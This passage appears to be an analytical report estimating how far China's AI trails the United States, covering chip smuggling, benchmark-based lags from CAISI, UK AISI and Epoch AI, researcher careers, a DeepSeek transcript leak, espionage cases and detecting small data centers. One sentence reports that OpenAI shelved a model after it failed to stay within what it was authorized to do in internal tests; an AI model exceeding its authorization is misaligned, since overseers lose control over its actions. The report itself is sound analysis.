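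Smuggling could explain the missing $3.2 billion. Someone moving restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to hide their destination from the Malaysian authorities, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. At Supermicro prices, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

The pattern also has possible innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by the country where a product was made, so China could record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as a Malaysian import, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through its ports, and some of the servers may not contain AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

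The gap could also miss some smuggling. Hsu's false shipping documents described some of his chips as adapter cards, and a comparison of server shipments wouldn't detect those, or servers that reached China through Thailand or Taiwan. Adding the 180,000 H100e to the twelve cases could count some servers twice. The trade records make large-scale smuggling more plausible, but they don't help much in choosing between detection rates of 25% and 50%.

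### What smuggling does to China's total

Epoch AI says that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of what China had imported lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025, which puts that lawful and domestic stock at about 1.2 million. It also says that its median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. (Epoch AI's other rounded ratio, a third of China's total, gives a lawful and domestic stock of 1.3 million instead.)

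The next table holds the lawful and domestic stock at 1.2 million and changes only the amount of smuggling. For comparison, the five largest American cloud companies owned about 71% of the world's computing power, or nearly 16 million H100e.

| Smuggled chips | China's total | China's share of the world | The five American companies' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e | 7% | About 10 times |
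| 660,000 H100e | 1.9 million H100e | 8% | About 8 times |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 13% | Nearly 6 times |

Smuggling alone therefore makes China's total computing power uncertain by nearly a factor of two. Smuggled chips provide a fifth of that total in the top row and more than half in the bottom row. An official assessing how well export controls are working would reach very different conclusions from those two shares.

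Counting smuggled chips doesn't change the ranking. Even if every smuggled chip had come from the American companies' own data centers, smugglers would have had to move about 7 million H100e, a third of the world's AI computing power, for China to catch up. Prosecutors and journalists would have had to miss about 98% of the smuggling, and the American companies would have had to overlook the loss of nearly half their chips.

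Smuggling has a larger effect on estimates of China's growth. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate, it would have added more than half as much computing power in 2026 as Epoch AI expects from Huawei. The actual amount may be lower, because investigators have broken up several large operations and Washington's November rules require licenses for many chip shipments to Southeast Asia, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The number of court cases won't be a good guide to whether these measures work, because stricter enforcement can produce more cases even while smuggling falls.

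Some of the uncertainty about location may also matter less for estimating how much computing power Chinese developers use. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Megaspeed lawfully rented computing power in Malaysia to the Chinese company Alibaba. If the missing 50,000 chips are in Malaysia, the smuggling estimate should exclude them, but Chinese developers may still have been using them.

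Beijing can find out the true figure much more easily than Washington can. Chinese companies know what they have bought, and because the trade is legal in China, they have less reason to hide it from their own government. The range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e is what outsiders can estimate from public evidence, and China's leaders may already have a much narrower one.

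## What released models and benchmark results show about who is ahead

Released models show what a country's developers have built, rather than what its chips would let them build. Evaluators usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. To measure a capability lag, they combine several benchmarks into one scale and find how long ago the leader's models first reached the follower's current score.

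### Turning scores into months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, borrows its scale from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the ability score for each model and the difficulty score for each task that best fit the results. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

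Epoch AI's own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also combines many benchmarks. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Converting points into months is hard because developers release models at intervals and a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three solutions: count from the release of the frontier model scoring just above the follower, count from the one scoring just below, or compare trend lines. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is therefore five months counting from the model above and over eight counting from the model below. It was also about six points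 behind the best model at the time, which is just over five months at the trend rate.

Epoch AI's best-known estimate uses a more lenient rule. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, with earlier leading models. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results at random and recalculated the scores. The open model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. By this rule, open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

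The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap was 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The same test results can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the definition.

### Open models and Chinese models

The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. OpenAI and Google have both published open-weight models, and Alibaba sells access to some models without publishing their weights. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

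In early 2026, open-weight models and Chinese models trailed the leading models by nearly the same amount, because Chinese companies made the best open models. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 also scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. But the two lags could easily diverge again. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if China's models were as good as before. A strong open model from an American company would shorten the open-weight lag without any progress in China.

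Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap has grown slightly. The difference between seven months and four therefore doesn't mean that China is catching up.

### What government evaluators found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

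The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied a lot by subject. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%.

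In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese open-weight model level with GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The gap appears to have narrowed quickly from eight months, though some of the improvement may come from the change of tests. The July results don't include a test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weaker areas, and GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

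The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on the same two models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI concluded that the models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

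That range seems slightly generous to DeepSeek. On the simulated network, its model did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cybersecurity even when it was new.

| Evaluator | Models tested | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |
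| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

All of these lags measure how long it took to match earlier models. GLM-5.2 took four months to match a model from February, but that doesn't mean a Chinese model would match the leading American models from April by August. UK AISI makes the same point, because two of those April models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

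Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, gives some idea of the gap with the leading American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes didn't estimate from these results how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

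By late November the general gap was probably wider than in the spring. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months and warned that the gap could reach nine months. He also reported scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis of 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why other analysts see parity

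Other analysts say there is hardly any gap left between the US and China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

A 3% gap in scores is consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's scale, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points, which is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158. At that rate, a 3% gap is about four months. Easy tests also make percentage gaps look small, because models that score 97% and 99% in mathematics may be far apart on harder work.

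Some of the disagreement is real, though. Stanford says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that the United States has never lost it. Rankings can also change quickly, so a snapshot from July would have made China look stronger than one from September. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) had it ninth by mid-September, after a run of American releases.

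In August, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Rhodium Group concluded in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China was at parity with a bloc of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and six other partners. Their rating for models counts adoption as well as performance, which helps China because its models are cheap and free to download. They still called those models "near-frontier" and expected China to need some months to match Mythos. Their verdict is useful for judging whose models the world will use, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the best American models are more capable.

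American officials have tended to accept that China is months behind. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lag at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind, but that Americans keep describing it as about to catch up because they mistake its resources and ambitions for results.

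### What can distort a lag

The simplest problem is that a model may have seen the questions before. Questions from public benchmarks are on the internet and can end up in the training data, and developers can also train models on similar ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap would give roughly CAISI's estimate of eight months, though CAISI's figure is for a single model. Some subjects are also harder to train for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months.

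Private tests can instead understate how well Chinese models perform. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is harder to account for. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using it to extract abilities from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

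According to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones, so their scores understate the real gap. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at developing cyberattacks than its general ranking implied. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on cybersecurity.

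A Chinese model that learned to attack networks through distillation, by training on an American model's outputs, can still attack them, so its benchmark score is a fair guide to the immediate threat. The score is a worse guide to how well Chinese developers would do on their own. If American companies cut off access, a developer that relied on their outputs would probably fall further behind, and nobody outside these companies can say by how much.

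The test setup also affects scores. Evaluators run models inside a harness, which is software that gives them tools and limits how much text they can process. A special prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards off, which is right for measuring ability but makes them more capable than the versions most customers can use.

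Giving every model the same amount of text also leaves out differences in price. One attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. For jobs where one success in many tries is enough, the practical gap could be much smaller than the lag suggests, unless the job includes a step that the cheaper model can never do.

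Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, instead of eight. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found that the model performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI has an interest too, since it belongs to a government that wants American models to win. When NIST, its parent agency, published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, it quoted the Commerce Secretary's claim that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 did not flatter American companies, and UK AISI found the same four-month gap on its short tasks. Errors in these tests could plausibly change the gap by several months, but there is little sign that they hide a Chinese lead.

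### From a model back to its computing power

A published model also gives some information about the computing power behind it. A common approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. The weights don't show the number of training tokens, so the developer has to disclose it or an analyst has to estimate it. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 22 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula then gives about 36 trillion training tokens.

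With a closed model, outsiders usually know neither number. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative" and has none for most of the models released in 2026. Leaked accounts of training hardware can help, but benchmark scores are a very poor substitute:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
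| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher. Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, if the estimate is right, and scored only one point higher. Better methods and data explain some of this, and distillation may explain some of the rest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that Z.ai's skill is the simplest explanation for how such a small Chinese model could match the leading public American ones.

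Even an exact figure for training compute would reveal little about a country's computing stock. If chips ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, training DeepSeek-V3.2 would take about 82,000 H100 equivalents one day, roughly what Huawei's Horinger campus has now. China's total is probably more than 20 times that. The training figure also leaves out failed experiments and the computing needed to serve users. A published model therefore shows only the minimum computing power its developer had.

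### Models that nobody can download

Released models also show only the minimum a developer can do, since its internal models may be better. Epoch AI warns that its index leaves out models without enough public test results, and that leading closed developers don't always release their best work.

Three American models show how much outsiders can learn anyway. The first is Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. In April, Lohn said China would have to steal it to understand it. By July, CAISI had published its scores. It got 80% on PortBench and 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 61% and 38% for Opus 4.8. A Chinese official could use those scores to rank the model without stealing anything, but not to learn how it worked or to look for weaknesses that CAISI hadn't tested.

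The public knows less about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. A rival could learn from this that the model existed and why OpenAI was holding it back, but not how capable it was.

The third model, which OpenAI had not released, became known in October when the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had produced, The Next Web reported. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so rivals can confirm those results without access to the model. But rivals can't tell how many problems the model failed to solve or how much computing the successes took.

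These cases don't show that every powerful internal model becomes known, because a model that stayed secret couldn't be on the list. All three also come from American companies that want customers and investors to know what they can do. A military laboratory would have less reason to publicize its work.

Withheld models can make the gap between countries larger or smaller than the released models suggest:

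Lag between internal models = lag between released models + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose Chinese releases are six months behind American ones, and American developers wait four months before releasing a model while Chinese developers wait one. Chinese developers are then nine months behind in what they have built. If the delays were reversed, they would be only three months behind. Chinese developers that compete by giving models away have good reason to release them quickly, so the first case seems more likely. But to be sure, an American official would need to know about unreleased Chinese models, which testing released ones can't reveal.

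## What researchers' careers, leaks and espionage reveal

The people who build an unreleased model know what it can do and how they made it. Outsiders can sometimes learn from these researchers' papers, job choices and private remarks. Careers are the easiest to study because researchers put their names on papers and list their employers on public profiles.

### Counting researchers

Analysts usually track researchers' careers by taking the papers from a leading conference and looking up each author's first degree, any later degrees and current employer. They use the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin, so someone with a first degree from Beijing and a job in California counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States.

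The newest count of where AI researchers work is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in the field. Of those traced, 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%.

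China leads this count because it educates so many researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 5,903 of the authors had first degrees from China and 1,369 from the United States. China then lost a net 1,729 people to other countries, leaving 4,174, while the United States gained a net 2,145, bringing it to 3,514.

This measure puts China ahead of the United States, reversing the usual ranking, which none of Epoch AI's published estimates of chips or models does. The Economist used the same method on a separate sample of almost 4,000 authors from the same conference and also put China ahead, by 37% to 32%. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, so the order depends on whom the analysts count.

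The Economist says NeurIPS papers may overstate China's strength because Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion and America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. China's lead in Ma and Yang's sample is 660 people, or about 1,650 if authors outside the sample are similar. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design. Four research teams of that size would have more people than even the larger estimate of China's lead, if none of their members published at the conference.

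These counts show the size and origin of a country's research base, but they are a poor guide to its current results. Many of the authors decided where to study years ago, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* cites experts who warn that the effects of recent American visa restrictions and funding cuts may not show up yet. A talent count is therefore more useful for guessing where a country will be in ten years than for judging its best model today.

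### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Analysts can also use author lists to study a single company. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The lists alone give a rough picture of the organization. For the V3 model, DeepSeek credited 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance.

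The two researchers used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to trace career histories, and found affiliations for 201 of the authors. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had held an American affiliation at some point, usually for a single year. Johnston and Zegart's update for the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had a past or present American affiliation, and most of them now work in China.

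OpenAlex has to decide which papers belong to the same person, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) found that OpenAlex's precision was "not high". One profile for "Zhang Zhiguo" listed three unrelated sets of institutions and probably combined three people. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a user describes a record that seems to combine an author with a biomedical researcher.

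The DeepSeek study probably contains some of these errors. Its list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center in Houston, which are unlikely places to find people who build language models. It also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, which would be unusual for someone running a Chinese company. That history may belong to someone else with the same name.

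When two researchers with the same name are mistaken for one, a person who never left China can appear to have had a foreign employer, so the true share of home-grown researchers could be higher than 53.5%. The same mistake makes the findings about American-trained researchers less reliable. Johnston and Zegart found that this group had the most citations, but a record that merges two people also combines their citations.

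The affiliations of the other 85 authors are unknown. The home-grown share would be 41% if all of them had worked abroad and 65% if none had. The main finding, that DeepSeek can recruit a large part of its staff without relying on foreign training, holds throughout that range.

### What people take with them

A researcher who has worked on a large model knows which methods failed, how the team mixed its data and what went wrong when it added more chips. Satellite images show none of this, and developers rarely publish their failures, even when they publish the finished model.

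This knowledge can save a lot of computing power. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. Much of the rest goes to experiments. A new employee who remembers which experiments failed at a previous company could save the new one from repeating them. Outsiders would see only that the company had built a better model than its chips seemed to allow, and they couldn't tell whether it had got the idea from a new employee or developed it independently.

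The number of researchers who move is a poor guide to how much their moves matter, because a count gives everyone equal weight. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and only ten had gone to work for Chinese institutions. But one of those ten was Yang Zhilin, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

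Much of what Yang learned at a university was probably public, since he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. A researcher who moved between two commercial laboratories would take more secrets with them. Career data can show such a move, but not what the researcher remembered or whether the new employer used it.

### Travel and hiring restrictions

Both governments try to limit this kind of transfer. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Beijing has adopted rules that let it bar citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. For years, the United States has restricted visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of merging military and civilian technology.

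American institutions have added their own restrictions. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. ICAS cites a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Simon (2026) argues that American limits on educational exchange weaken the US talent base more than they harm China.

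The effect is hard to see in the totals so far. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. Yet Ma and Yang found that the share of America's top researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Both can be true because the first figure covers new arrivals in a broad group, while the second covers everyone already working in a small elite.

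Travel restrictions are stronger evidence of a secret breakthrough when governments rarely impose them for other reasons. A government has more reason to keep people at home if they know something valuable, but it may also restrict travel out of general caution or to stop foreign companies from hiring its engineers. Suppose one laboratory in ten has made a secret breakthrough, and the government limits travel at 90% of those laboratories and 60% of the others. Learning that a particular laboratory has travel limits would then raise the chance that it has a breakthrough only from 10% to 14%. If the government limited travel at just 5% of the others, the chance would rise to 67%.

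Broad rules like Beijing's and Washington's are closer to the first case. A sudden ban on one laboratory's staff would be much more informative, though outsiders would still have to guess the reason. The broad rules do suggest that both governments think their researchers know things the other side doesn't, which is some evidence against the strong claim that nothing valuable remains hidden.

### The DeepSeek leak

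In July 2026 Liang Wenfeng answered investors' questions for about four hours during DeepSeek's first institutional fundraising round. The discussion was supposed to be private, but a transcript soon circulated online. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked several of the transcript's hardware claims against published chip specifications and their own engineering estimates.

The most specific claim was that DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei AI chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a ratio of four to one. The two analysts' figures imply a ratio of about three to one for Huawei's 910C and between 4.5 and 5.1 to one for the newer 950 series. Liang's number falls between the two, so it is about right, though it doesn't exactly match either chip.

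The ratio also depends on the job. These are their estimates for a more specific comparison, with Nvidia's GB300:

| What the comparison measures | Ascend 950DT chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Running models for users | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Raw computing speed | About 5 |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 |

Four to one is therefore a reasonable ratio for running models, but it is much too favorable to Huawei for training them. Someone who applied Liang's remark to training as well could overestimate China's training capacity by a factor of two or more.

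They then compared what 16,000 chips could process with demand for DeepSeek's paid services, which they put at 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could realistically process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the small V4 Flash model, but only 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion if they ran the larger V4 Pro. The fleet could therefore plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers as long as most of them use Flash.

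None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips from the start. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but that could mean only the later, less demanding stages. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, DeepSeek still appears to keep its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the transcript is authentic. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a follow-on funding round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. This suggests that a real conversation leaked, but the circulating text may still contain inaccuracies. The two analysts assessed the claims but did not authenticate the document, and a forger who knew the industry would also have picked plausible numbers. Even if Liang said all of it, he was seeking money from his listeners and had a reason to present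 DeepSeek favorably.

The leak also reveals much less about China than about DeepSeek. Depending on which model they are, 16,000 Huawei chips equal about 8,000 to 12,000 H100e, or roughly half a percent of China's estimated total. The leak could show an American official how one important company was dividing its work between Huawei and Nvidia chips, which no satellite image would show. The official would hardly need to change an estimate of China's total.

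A deliberate disclosure can be just as revealing. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. Huawei's 910C has 128 GB, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham could rule it out. They concluded that Meituan had probably used the older 910B or something similar, and that the final run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published the actual duration, so outsiders can't check how well the chips performed.

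### Proven theft and suspected theft

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets was from an American company and was intended to benefit a Chinese one. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole thousands of pages of confidential information.

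The espionage convictions did not last. According to Business Today (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He set those seven counts aside and left the seven theft convictions in place. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and about $190,000 in restitution. (Reports of the fine differ: Business Today gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.)

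The courts have established that Ding stole Google's secrets. Prosecutors also had documents indicating that Zhisuan, the company he founded in China in 2023, planned to copy and improve Google's large-scale computing platform. Neither the theft nor the plan proves that Zhisuan built such a platform or that the Chinese government received anything. The case is nearly useless as a measure of China's progress. It is better evidence that Google knew things about large computing systems that Ding thought worth stealing.

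Other accusations deserve more caution. Sheehan and Zhuang recall high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed on further investigation. Counting indictments would therefore exaggerate theft, but convictions alone would leave out thieves who were never detected, and there may be many.

Investigators can look for smuggled chips when they eventually go on sale in China, but a stolen document may never appear anywhere. Copying a document also leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft. If a Chinese agency had copied the test results of an unreleased American model, it could know the size of the gap between the two countries' AI far better than any public analyst, while the US government still believed the results were secret.

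## What outside observers still cannot see

Outsiders have trouble detecting theft, finding small or hidden data centers, identifying who uses the known ones, telling what their chips are running, following progress in algorithms and judging what governments intend. Better public data would help with some of these problems, but others would require access to the buildings, records or people involved.

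### Small and hidden data centers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower. By contrast, a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

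The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's test of software that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

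Searching a country for data centers is harder than recognizing one in an image. If a country has a million large buildings and image-recognition software wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to check 10,000 false alarms.

In practice, analysts miss many sites well above 10 MW. Epoch AI says sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and that some are too obscure for any news story or database to mention. Its catalogue also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. So much of the missing computing power is probably in ordinary buildings that nobody has tried to hide, and analysts could find a lot of it with more images and staff.

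For sites below 10 MW, analysts need other evidence. Electricity records could show a heavy load that hardly changes from day to night, but only if the utility shares them. Cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States alone. For the smallest sites, the best evidence would probably come from an employee or an inspector.

A small site's importance depends on what it could do. The next table shows this for two models, using the earlier estimates of their training compute and assuming that the chips run at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and both columns leave out experiments before the final run.

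| Site's capacity | Would satellite images reveal it? | Time to train DeepSeek-V3.2 | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Yes, unless someone hid it well | 1 day | 13 days |
| 10,000 H100e | Usually | 8 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100e | Rarely | 12 weeks | 3.5 years |
| 100 H100e | Almost never | 2 years | 35 years |

The final training run for a model that was among China's best a year ago could therefore have taken place at a site too small to recognize from space. Such a site would be a serious problem for a strict agreement. One proposed treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 1,000 H100e could exceed in under three weeks. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

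Small sites matter much less for judging who is ahead. At the end of 2025, the five largest American cloud companies had about 14 million H100e more than China. Hiding that much computing power in sites of 10,000 H100e each would take 1,400 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably missed many in China. The hidden sites would also need chips, which analysts count separately.

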